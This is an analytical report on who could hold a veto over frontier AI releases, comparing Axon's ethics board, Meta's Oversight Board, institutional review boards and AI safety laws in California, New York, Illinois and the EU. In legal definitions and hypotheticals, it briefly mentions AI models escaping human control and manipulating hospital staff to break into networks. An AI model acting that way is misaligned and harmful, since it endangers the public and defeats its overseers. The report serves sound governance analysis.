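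Axon has since built a large business in other drones. DroneLife (2025) describes a Sky-Hero drone that police fly inside buildings to see what is there before they enter. CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026) reports that Axon said in November 2026 it would make that investment and become Skydio's exclusive distributor in the United States and Canada. Neither report mentions a drone armed with a Taser.

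If Axon still doesn't sell a Taser drone, the board's majority got the result it wanted, but the board may not have caused it. The school version had obvious practical problems. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and a drone can't open a classroom door, so Axon suggested cutting holes in the doors.

The board disbanded after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice-president led the council and that it had no public reports on the company's website. Axon (2026) called the council independent in an October 2026 press release and said it provides "ongoing input and feedback". The resignations drew attention to the drone, but Axon replaced the board with a body that appears less independent.

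### Why the Oversight Board can overturn a correct decision

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals from people who disagree with the company's decision to remove a post or leave it up. When Meta was still called Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg argued in a letter (Facebook, 2019) that private companies should not make so many important decisions about speech on their own.

Meta's Oversight Board can find that a removal followed a rule but conflicted with the values behind it. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), members decide whether Meta's action was consistent with the company's "content policies and values". A board that checked only whether moderators had followed the rules would have to uphold every decision that applied a bad rule correctly. The charter describes free expression as "paramount" but requires it to be balanced against authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. When members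 consider the effect of removing a post, they must also pay particular attention to human rights norms on free expression.

Meta seems to have expected such cases. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) listed disagreement about "the underlying policy or policies" among the factors that make a case suitable for review. The board's bylaws don't narrow the test either. They set out procedure, and the charter prevails if the two conflict (Oversight Board, 2025).

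This is close to an acceptability judgement, but members don't simply apply their own ethics. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Special Collection of the Case Law on Freedom of Expression* (2022) describes the board's main task as assessing consistency. Meta wrote both the rules and the values the board applies, so it can't easily dismiss a ruling as an outsider's opinion. But a commitment to both expression and safety can support either side of many disputes, which leaves members a lot of discretion.

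### A video from a bus in Brazil

A ruling from August 2026 comes close to overturning a correct application of the rules. In December 2025 someone in Brazil posted an Instagram video of a man on a bus holding his genitals through his clothes beside a woman. The caption raised concerns about women's safety. Meta removed the video under its policy on adult sexual exploitation.

That policy's exception for posts that raise awareness apparently covered only unwanted sexual touching, so a moderator could reasonably have decided that it didn't apply, since the man in the video was touching himself. Meta's internal guidance also appeared to require removing some images of public masturbation, even in posts condemning harassment, according to NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta*.

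The board nevertheless ruled that the removal was wrong. It said the post should have stayed up with an age restriction and a warning screen because it was meant to raise awareness. Meta restored the post with both after the board intervened.

The example isn't perfect. The board also criticised gaps between Meta's public policies and its internal guidance, so the removal may have followed the guidance but breached the published policy.

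The board recommended extending the exception to other forms of sexual violence. Meta can decline, in which case moderators might remove the next such video for the same reason.

### Binding rulings and advisory recommendations

Under the charter, Meta must promptly carry out the board's decision on a post unless doing so could break the law. The board can't hear a case if its decision could lead to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. When identical posts appear in a similar context, Meta must consider whether it can feasibly apply the decision to them too.

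The board's policy recommendations are only advice, but Meta must consider them and explain publicly what it does in response. Meta can also ask the board for an opinion on a policy, and that opinion is always advisory.

Two cases from September 2026 show the difference. One concerned a fake video that attributed an invented statement about refugees to a Scottish councillor. Meta had left it up, arguing that none of its trusted partners had flagged it and that it did not directly interfere with voting, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). The Oversight Board found in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* that the video contained hate speech and should be removed. This was an ordinary compliance finding, since Meta's own rules already banned hate speech.

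The other case concerned a manipulated video of a Muslim campaigner. Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the board ordered Meta to remove both videos and made nine recommendations. Meta had to obey the orders, but it could reject the recommendations and had 60 days to respond to them.

The Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), a web page the board keeps up to date, listed more than 250 recommendations in September 2026. Meta had implemented or was working on 60% of them, leaving roughly 100 that it had not started. The published total doesn't distinguish minor changes from major ones.

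The page has no figure for overturned decisions. Such a figure would be a poor measure of the board's power because Meta sometimes reverses its decision once the board picks a case. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* describes a ruling that "overturned" the removal of a post Meta had already restored. The board also chooses difficult cases, so its results don't show how often Meta's ordinary decisions are wrong.

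### Who pays and appoints the members

Meta funds an irrevocable trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds the board through a separate company, which holds the members' contracts. Meta chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to select the other original members. The board now votes on new members, and the separate company's managers formally appoint them.

Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The trustees can't remove members for their decisions about posts. Removal requires a breach of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the other members, and approval from the managers and trustees. Members are much better protected than those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who serve one-year terms.

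Meta also can't change the charter unless a majority of the board and of the individual trustees agree. But it funds the board and writes the content policies, so it still has considerable influence over the board's future and the rules the board applies.

### How far these powers carry over to a model release

| | Axon's drone pilot | A post on Facebook | A frontier model release |
|---|---|---|---|
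| When the board acts | Before the pilot | Usually after publication, on appeal | Before release, if it is to prevent harm |
| Cost of refusal | Delay to an early project | Usually very little | Possibly months of lost sales |
| Undoing a mistake | Easy before any drones exist | Meta can remove or restore the post | Often hard, and impossible for copied weights |
| Evidence | Confidential plans | Mostly the post itself | Mostly confidential tests |

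Meta's example shows that a large company will accept binding decisions from outsiders when each decision is small, such as whether to remove a post. Meta kept the final say over its policies, which affect billions of users. Stopping a flagship model is closer in importance to changing one of those policies, so Meta's willingness to obey the board is weak evidence that an AI developer would accept a veto over releases.

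The Oversight Board's standard would be easier to copy. An AI developer could tell its review board to check releases against both the company's safety framework and its published values. The board could then refuse a voice model that helped callers fake a kidnapping, because the model conflicted with the company's commitment to people's safety. The board would need only the power to stop releases, as research ethics committees can stop studies. It wouldn't need an equivalent of the Oversight Board's power to restore posts, which would let outsiders order a release.

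Speed would be a problem for a release board. The ruling on the Brazilian video came after about eight months, and Axon's board deliberated for more than a year. A release board would need to see evidence during development. Otherwise it would have to choose between a rushed decision and a very expensive delay.

Axon's dispute is closer to a model release because it concerned a whole product and involved confidential information. That confidentiality also means advisers can't count on public pressure. The board's members had signed nondisclosure agreements covering unreleased products, and their report discussed only details that Axon had already made public. If an AI developer kept a model's test results secret, an adviser might be able to resign over the release but not be free to explain what was wrong with it.

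## Institutional review boards and their power to refuse research

Institutional review boards (IRBs) are internal committees at American universities and hospitals that examine research on people before it begins. They can refuse a study, and officials of the institution cannot overrule the refusal. Axon's advisers lacked this power. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) traces the boards to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African American men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972. The Service did not tell the men their diagnosis or offer them penicillin when it became available.

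The Common Rule is the federal regulation that governs most of these boards. A board can refuse a study that complies with the institution's policies, because the rule allows approval only if the risks are reasonable. The rule also restricts which risks the board may weigh.

### What a board can do

The Common Rule applies to research on people that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. According to the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an institution must promise in writing to follow the rule before a federal department will fund such research. It must normally also certify that an IRB has approved the study, and researchers may not start until the funding department receives that certificate. Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India started before its board had decided. A federally funded study that did the same would break the law, even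 if the board later approved it.

The current federal regulation, published on eCFR, gives an institutional review board authority to approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. The board can also send someone to observe the research, including the consent process. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year. Researchers must ask the board before changing an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to participants.

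A board can suspend or end its approval if researchers don't follow its requirements or if the study has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. These grounds are narrower than the grounds for refusing a new study, so members can't use this power to withdraw an approval merely because they regret it.

### How ethical judgement enters the legal test

To approve a study, the board must normally find that it meets all of these requirements:

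- The researchers have minimised the risks, using procedures consistent with sound research design.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge.
- The choice of participants is fair.
- The researchers will seek informed consent and document it, unless the rule allows an exception.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will monitor the data for signs of harm and protect participants' privacy.

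The study also needs additional safeguards if its participants are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, as children and prisoners are.

The second requirement calls for an ethical judgement. Suppose researchers want to try a new painkiller on 200 people, and a similar drug damaged the liver of about one patient in 100. They should expect about two injuries. A board might accept that risk if the drug could relieve cancer pain that no other treatment relieves, but refuse it if the drug were for mild headaches. The rule has no formula for deciding how many injuries are too many. The participants' consent doesn't settle the matter either, because consent is a separate requirement.

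A board that finds the risk unreasonable is therefore applying the law. To review compliance, it has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But the IRB applies a standard set by regulation, which the institution can't rewrite. The board could still refuse the headache trial even if the hospital's own policy allowed it.

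The rule's wording leaves room for a board to refuse a study that meets every requirement on the list. The board may approve a study only if it meets the requirements, but the rule doesn't oblige the board to approve every study that does. In practice, members with a serious ethical objection to a study's risks could usually base it on the requirement that risks be "reasonable", because that word is so broad.

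### The bar on long-range effects

Under the rule, board members should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks. A board should therefore not refuse a survey of drug users because the results might help a campaign to legalise drugs. The rule includes no reason for this restriction, but without it a board could block research just because its members disliked the possible effects of the findings.

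The restriction also excludes some real dangers. Suppose a university asks volunteers to record their voices so that researchers can study how well software imitates them. The board must consider whether a thief could steal the recordings and impersonate the volunteers, but it should not consider whether criminals might use the published method to fake a stranger's kidnapping.

Human subjects are only those living people whom researchers deal with directly to obtain information about them, or whose identifiable private information researchers use. *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* (Chodos and Lee, 2015) points out that some studies of hospitals have no human subjects, although staff could suffer if the findings identified their workplace. Federal rules don't specify what review, if any, these studies need, so boards may treat similar studies differently.

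### Members, votes and reasons

An IRB must have at least five members from varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with scientific matters and at least one with nonscientific matters. One must have no other connection with the institution and no close relative there. This outsider may have only one vote in five, so the requirement is a modest safeguard against the board favouring its employer. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but can't otherwise take part in the review. Outside experts may advise but not vote.

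A majority of the board's members must attend the meeting, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. A majority of those present must approve the study, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On a ten-member board, at least six must attend, and if exactly six do, a study needs four votes.

The chair or another experienced member can review some low-risk studies alone. That reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only a full meeting of the board can disapprove a study. This prevents one very cautious member from stopping a study that the others would allow.

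A board that refuses a study must give the researcher its reasons in writing and a chance to respond in person or in writing. The minutes must record who attended, how many members voted for and against, the basis for refusing the study or requiring changes, and a summary of how members resolved disputed issues. The public usually can't watch the discussion, but federal officials can inspect these records. Nobody outside OpenAI has comparable access to records of the delays that its directors' committee requested.

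### Officials may refuse but may not approve

Under section 46.112 of the Common Rule, an institution's officials may review and refuse a study that an IRB has approved, but they may not approve a study that no IRB has approved. The Food and Drug Administration uses the same wording for research under its own regulations, in eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*.

The board can therefore stop research but can't require it. A hospital director can cancel an approved trial because she thinks it is too expensive, but she can't go ahead with a trial the board has refused, even if it would bring the hospital a $5 million grant and she thinks the members were too cautious. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, can override the Safety Advisory Group for being too cautious.

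This arrangement can also block good research. The Common Rule doesn't create a higher body within the institution to hear appeals, so a researcher who believes the board is wrong has to persuade it, change the study, or perhaps try another board. Section 46.112 requires approval by "an IRB" and doesn't expressly rule out asking a second one. For research at several American institutions, however, the federal funder either chooses the board or decides whether to accept the one the lead institution proposes, which makes it harder to seek out a more lenient one.

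An institution cannot override an IRB's refusal, but a federal department can sometimes waive the requirement for IRB approval. The head of the department has the final say on whether the Common Rule covers an activity, and may waive some or all of the rule for particular research unless another law forbids this. The department must normally publish its justification, and the procedures used in place of the rule must be consistent with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics.

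### How consistently boards decide

Researchers running one study at many sites have sometimes had to submit the same plan to a different board at each site, which creates a natural test of whether boards agree.

The widest disagreement appears in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006), which tracked the review of a single observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the reviews, more than two years' work for one person.

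*Variation in local institutional review board evaluations of a multicenter patient safety* describes a smaller comparison with similar results. Researchers planned two-day visits to five hospitals to look for hazards in heart surgery. One board exempted the study from review and from the consent requirement. Another put it before the full committee and required spoken consent from patients and operating room staff. Approval took six weeks to six months.

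In other studies, boards reached the same main decision. *How Variability in the IRB Review Process Impacts Minimal-Risk Multisite Health Services* (Petersen, Simpson and colleagues, 2012) reports on a trial that offered financial incentives for good treatment of high blood pressure. Petersen says in Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* that all 14 boards that made a determination found the risk minimal. She doubts that such a study justified such a rigorous process. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 hospitals received a standard plan for research on improving care, and all got approval without changes to the plan or the consent form. One hospital relied on another institution's board, so there were 13 separate reviews.

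These studies mostly concern low-risk research on how hospitals work, so they may not show how boards differ over dangerous drug trials. They do show that boards can disagree about procedure without disagreeing about risk. One board may order a full review and another a quick review, and both may conclude that the study is safe. The rejection in the 43-site study is more troubling because one board found the research unacceptable and the others allowed it.

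Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*. The studies contained much about how boards work and vary, but did not settle how well they protect people. Variation has become harder to observe since January 2020, when most federally covered research conducted at more than one American site had to start using a single board. This prevents boards from contradicting each other about the same study, but the single board can still be wrong.

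### When differing judgements are legitimate

Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin argued in the journal *Bioethics* in 2004 that differences between boards' decisions aren't always faults. They argued that boards have no access to a single moral truth by which others could judge their decisions. People can reasonably weigh the same risk and benefit differently, and different treatment in two places need not be unjust to the patients. They also thought a fair process mattered in itself. But they considered a decision bad if a board made it carelessly, irrationally, or because of a conflict of interest, even if another board could have reached the same decision honestly.

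This is a good defence of two boards that disagree about the painkiller trial after looking carefully at its risks. It is a weaker defence of some boards in the 43-site study. Moral disagreement hardly explains why twelve sites there asked for safety provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, or why two insisted on them.

The defence also depends on boards making the judgement. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions. Panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but half the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits. Among reviews where the risk was more than minimal, 21% did not address ways to reduce it. Members may have considered these matters privately before the meeting, but if nobody raises the comparison,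 they can't test each other's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

### Mission creep

In a well-known 2006 criticism in *Science*, *Mission Creep in the IRB World*, Gunsalus and colleagues argued that IRBs had taken on more work than they could do well, much of it on low-risk research. Unclear definitions brought in activities the system was not designed to cover. Fear of lawsuits and government sanctions encouraged boards to take exaggerated precautions and to concentrate on documents instead of hard ethical questions. On this view, a board can overregulate a harmless survey by correcting its consent form while giving a dangerous trial too little attention.

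The figures from Lidz and colleagues fit this criticism, since panels dealt with the consent form far more reliably than with the balance of risks. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* also supports the criticism, with evidence from research on putting proven treatments into everyday use. It describes a series of projects on depression care that sent more than 100 applications, amendments and renewals to 13 boards. The main danger in this type of research is usually a breach of confidentiality, so rules meant for clinical trials can suit it poorly.

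Some complaints about creep go too far, however. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* treats requests to change a study's design as typically outside a board's remit, but the Common Rule requires procedures consistent with sound design. If a trial has too few participants to produce a useful answer, even a small risk to them is hard to justify. A board may therefore be doing its job when it asks for more participants, though not when it asks for a more fashionable theory.

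### Do the boards protect people?

Sahoo and colleagues, who want similar vetoes over military uses of AI, claim that IRBs have "demonstrably constrained research harms". They point out that studies as abusive as Tuskegee are now rare. That is true, but public attitudes, professional training and the law have all changed since 1972, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the boards. They also claim that federal regulation protects boards and researchers from retaliation, but the sections of the Common Rule on membership, review and records contain no such protection.

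Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the two federal offices overseeing IRBs check whether boards follow regulations but have not assessed how well reviews protect people, which is difficult partly because no validated measure of effectiveness exists. Academic research has the same gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers on ethics review; 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants.

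Some single IRBs, including the largest, have also declined to take part in research on how they handle conflicts of interest and local knowledge, according to Relias Media's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions*. The case for IRBs therefore rests mainly on what they have the authority to prevent. Their authority is much better documented than that of any AI company's board, but nobody has measured how much harm it prevents.

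### What carries over to AI developers

IRBs show that an institution can function for decades while one of its committees holds a veto that managers can't override. They also show that such a committee can make ethical judgements under a written rule, by majority vote and with recorded reasons, and none of this depends on the subject being medicine.

An IRB's legal backing is harder to copy. A university that ignored its IRB would risk losing federal funding, but an AI developer that ignored its own review board would often only be breaking its own policy. OpenAI's directors' committee is an exception because of the company's commitments to the attorneys general. The Common Rule would rarely apply to an AI release, because it doesn't normally cover a company that tests a chatbot on customers with its own money, and selling a finished model is not research on people.

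An IRB also protects a defined group. The board knows roughly who will take part in a study, what could happen to them and whether they have agreed to it. The people most at risk from an AI model that helps with hacking may never use it, and nobody can ask for their consent. The harm comes from what others do with a new ability, so it resembles the long-range effects that IRBs are supposed to ignore. If an AI developer copied the Common Rule's list of risks exactly, its board would have to disregard much of the harm that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

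An IRB can also compare a proposed study with similar ones. A hospital's IRB may see dozens of studies that involve drawing blood, and it can notice when one researcher proposes to take far more than the others. The federal government has listed types of research that are suitable for expedited review. A board that examines a few frontier models a year, each with abilities the last one lacked, has little to compare them with. Microsoft's ethics reviewers handle hundreds of cases a year, so they are better placed to build up precedents.

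A mistaken refusal also does more damage at an AI company. When an IRB wrongly rejects a survey, a research team loses months of work, but the university carries on with its other studies. A developer may depend heavily on one flagship model, so its managers have a stronger reason to pressure the board or replace its members. One hospital's board took six months to review a two-day visit, which is longer than the interval between some of OpenAI's recent releases.

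## What the law requires: following the policy or judging the risk

Federal law authorizes an institutional review board to reject research, but the laws that cover frontier AI place duties on the developer and let it decide who inside the company may stop a release. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, and New York and Illinois soon will too. A company that signs the European Union's Code of Practice must also judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. New York passed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases but removed it three months later.

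### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

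The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. It must also cover "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could satisfy this clause with a review board, or perhaps with one compliance manager. The clause concerns whether staff carry out the framework, so it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a compliant release is a good idea.

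California also lets the company set its own thresholds and decide how much residual risk is too much. The law covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. Extortion is one of the listed crimes, but the hypothetical voice model that imitates a stranger's daughter would fall outside the definition unless one incident did harm on that scale.

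A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding. Executives who override a review board's finding that a release breaches the framework therefore expose the company to a penalty. If the board finds a release compliant but unacceptable, executives can override it without breaching the framework, unless the framework gave the board power to refuse.

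The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, the penalty is less than three hours' revenue. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

### Does the law reward narrow promises?

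One objection to SB 53 is that a company can avoid penalties by promising less. Suppose two companies test whether their models help people make poisons. One has promised not to release a model that answers more than 5% of restricted questions. The other has promised to review the results and apply suitable safeguards. Both companies release models that answer 6%. The company with the 5% limit has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the other probably hasn't broken its own.

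SB 53 excuses a company's false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but contains no such excuse for failing to follow its own framework. If the law had applied when Anthropic finished its tests three days late, the delay might have been a violation, though presumably not a severe one.

The company might respond by keeping its stricter standards in an internal document. SB 53 might still cover them, because it defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that a stricter internal protocol is part of the framework, whatever the company calls it. The same argument might apply to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even though OpenAI wrote a separate document for its legal duties. This possibility gives a cautious lawyer another reason not to put a strict standard in writing at all.

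If the safety team's real limit is a habit rather than a written rule, a new chief executive can drop it without telling anyone, and review board members who want to refuse a release have no text to cite.

There is a good case for the opposite view, though. A company's framework must address all ten topics, so the company can't stay silent on any of them. It must publish the framework, which lets employees, customers and rivals see how vague it is. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. A board can also rely more on a promise that the company can't break without consequences.

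The small penalty also weakens the objection. A company with $500 million in revenue would lose at most 0.2% of it for one violation, which is hardly enough to make it rewrite its safety policy with weaker promises. The publicity of a lawsuit might worry it more. However, such a small penalty may also fail to make executives keep the promises already in the policy.

The evidence of how companies have responded is ambiguous. Anthropic replaced most of its fixed conditions with written arguments in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. We would expect this kind of change if the objection were right, but Anthropic attributed it to competition from less careful developers.

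The incentive is probably real, but it mainly affects exact limits and deadlines, which a company can miss by accident. It should have much less effect on powers. If a framework let a review board refuse any release it considered unacceptable, the company would breach that commitment only by going ahead after a refusal, which executives are unlikely to do by mistake. SB 53 therefore gives a company little reason to leave a veto out of its framework, and would make overriding the veto punishable if the company included one.

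### Reporting a danger when the company has broken no rule

SB 53 also protects some employees who object to a compliant release. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to show that the company breached its framework.

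They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A review board staff member could use this channel to bring her concerns to the directors after the chief executive had rejected them. But the directors might not see her report until the model had been on sale for weeks, and the law doesn't require them to act on it.

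These protections cover employees, so outside members of a review board may not have them. Nondisclosure agreements could also bind those members, as they did Axon's advisers.

### The EU Code: release only if the risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories, and give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Under the Code's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

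The Code covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Signatories must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for others. METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the Code, lists possible risks to review, including threats to economic security, threats to freedom of expression and the concentration of power.

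The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to identify and analyse a model's risks, then determine whether they are acceptable. For this last step, the company sets "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four main risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why that method works.

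The company must then add a safety margin for possible errors in its assessment. Suppose it sets a tier that models reach by solving 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and a new model solves 44%. In earlier tests, outside experts got models to solve up to ten percentage points more of the tasks than the company's own testers had. With a ten-point margin, the company would treat the new model as having reached the tier, since its true score could be 54%. The margin must also allow for later improvements in the model and for people getting around its safeguards.

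The company may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment. These requirements apply to internal development and use as well as to release.

### Can a model satisfy every tier and still be unacceptable?

The board can reject a release that complies with company policy, because the company must find "the overall systemic risk" acceptable as well as each individual risk. Suppose a model falls just below the tiers for both hacking and manipulation. It can write very persuasive messages to hospital staff, then use the passwords they give away to break into the hospital's network. Either ability might be acceptable alone, but the company could reasonably find the combination unacceptable.

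The tiers may also be wrong. A company must review its framework at least once a year after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is materially inadequate. A near miss with a model that had satisfied every tier could be such a reason. A reviewer could then argue that the tiers no longer show whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code would support her request to update them.

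In both cases, a company that released the model would arguably breach the Code, even though the model had satisfied every tier. The reviewer would be making a judgement about acceptability that the Code requires. Executives could reply that the company chose its criteria, justified them and applied them correctly, so the risk is acceptable by the only method the Code requires. That reply is strongest when the criteria include a clear way to judge overall risk, and weak when the company has only added up the results for individual tiers and assumed that the total is acceptable.

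The developer still decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it has supplied an interim report and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith. In the report, the developer must justify its finding that the risks are acceptable, state when that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. A full description would presumably include a review board's objection. The chief executive could still override the board, but would find it harder to hide this from the regulator.

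### Oversight and assurance under the Code

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A large company that follows the arrangement below is presumed to have assigned that responsibility properly.

| Role | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of supervisory directors, or an independent council or board | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk |
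| Ownership | Executives in charge of work such as research or products | Manage the risks that their work creates |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't run that work, such as a chief risk officer | Helps with risk assessments and monitors the process |
| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit | Tells the overseers whether the process is adequate |

The Code separates the people who profit from a release from some of those who check it, so a head of product can't also be the executive who monitors the risk process. It requires the company to give people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. It also lists open "challenge of decisions" as one indicator of a healthy risk culture.

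But the overseers' job concerns the company's "processes and measures", and the Code doesn't assign the final decision on a release to them or to anyone else. A company could give that decision to the oversight committee, or let the chief executive decide and have the committee check that the process was sound.

Under METR's example framework, a governance board and an outside organisation should both approve a safety case for a model that can greatly speed up AI research before the company's own staff may use it. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the example's safeguards, so requiring both approvals would be the company's choice.

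### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In its original form, the law made it illegal for a large developer to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to a summary in the National Law Review, this meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model with no meaningful human intervention. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, DLA Piper lawyer Michael Atleson called such duties "fundamentally different" from describing risks.

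Under this ban, a company could have followed its framework perfectly and still broken the law. For example, its framework might have covered only biological weapons, while its new model could shut down hospital networks across a state without human help. The review board could have told executives that the release was probably illegal, and the executives couldn't have solved the problem by rewriting the framework.

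But a developer would have had little guidance on what "unreasonable" meant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Courts regularly decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, so the lack of guidance isn't a decisive objection to the ban. Still, a company deciding on a launch would have had no earlier AI cases to consult.

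Hochul had signed the law on condition that legislators would amend it, and she approved the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals and replaces the original article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended law no longer includes the ban or a requirement for a yearly independent audit.

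The version due to take effect on 1 January 2027 closely follows California's. It requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles the same ten topics, and it allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Department of Financial Services may add rules. Cooley mentions further reporting or publication requirements as a possibility, so this power doesn't look like a way to bring the ban back.

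The amendments also removed the Act's own protection for employees who report safety concerns. A reviewer in New York who opposes a compliant release will therefore have less support from the state's AI law than one in California.

### Auditors in Illinois and a voluntary accord

Illinois kept the kind of audit that New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

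Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the change as a move from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work. If a framework requires a review board's approval, an auditor should therefore be able to check whether the board met, saw the evidence and approved the release. An auditor who thought the framework itself was too weak would have less to report, because a model can be dangerous even if the company complied. The audit is also annual, so it may come long after a release.

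According to DLA Piper (2026), auditors must be independent and have access to all the materials they need. Developers must keep each unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an explicit right to see it. If an audit found that executives had ignored the review board, the state might have trouble getting the details.

Federal law could displace some of these duties. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Independent audits might survive in another form, since DLA Piper reports that lawmakers are also considering them in a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act.

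On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported. A board committee is a logical body to hold a veto, but a company can have a committee without giving it that power. OpenAI's committee could at first only make recommendations.

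### Does any of this give a review board a veto?

None of these laws gives an internal board a veto or requires a company to create one.

| | What the developer answers for | Legal support for refusing a release that meets the company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Following its own framework | Only if the framework gives the board that power |
| RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | Creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable |
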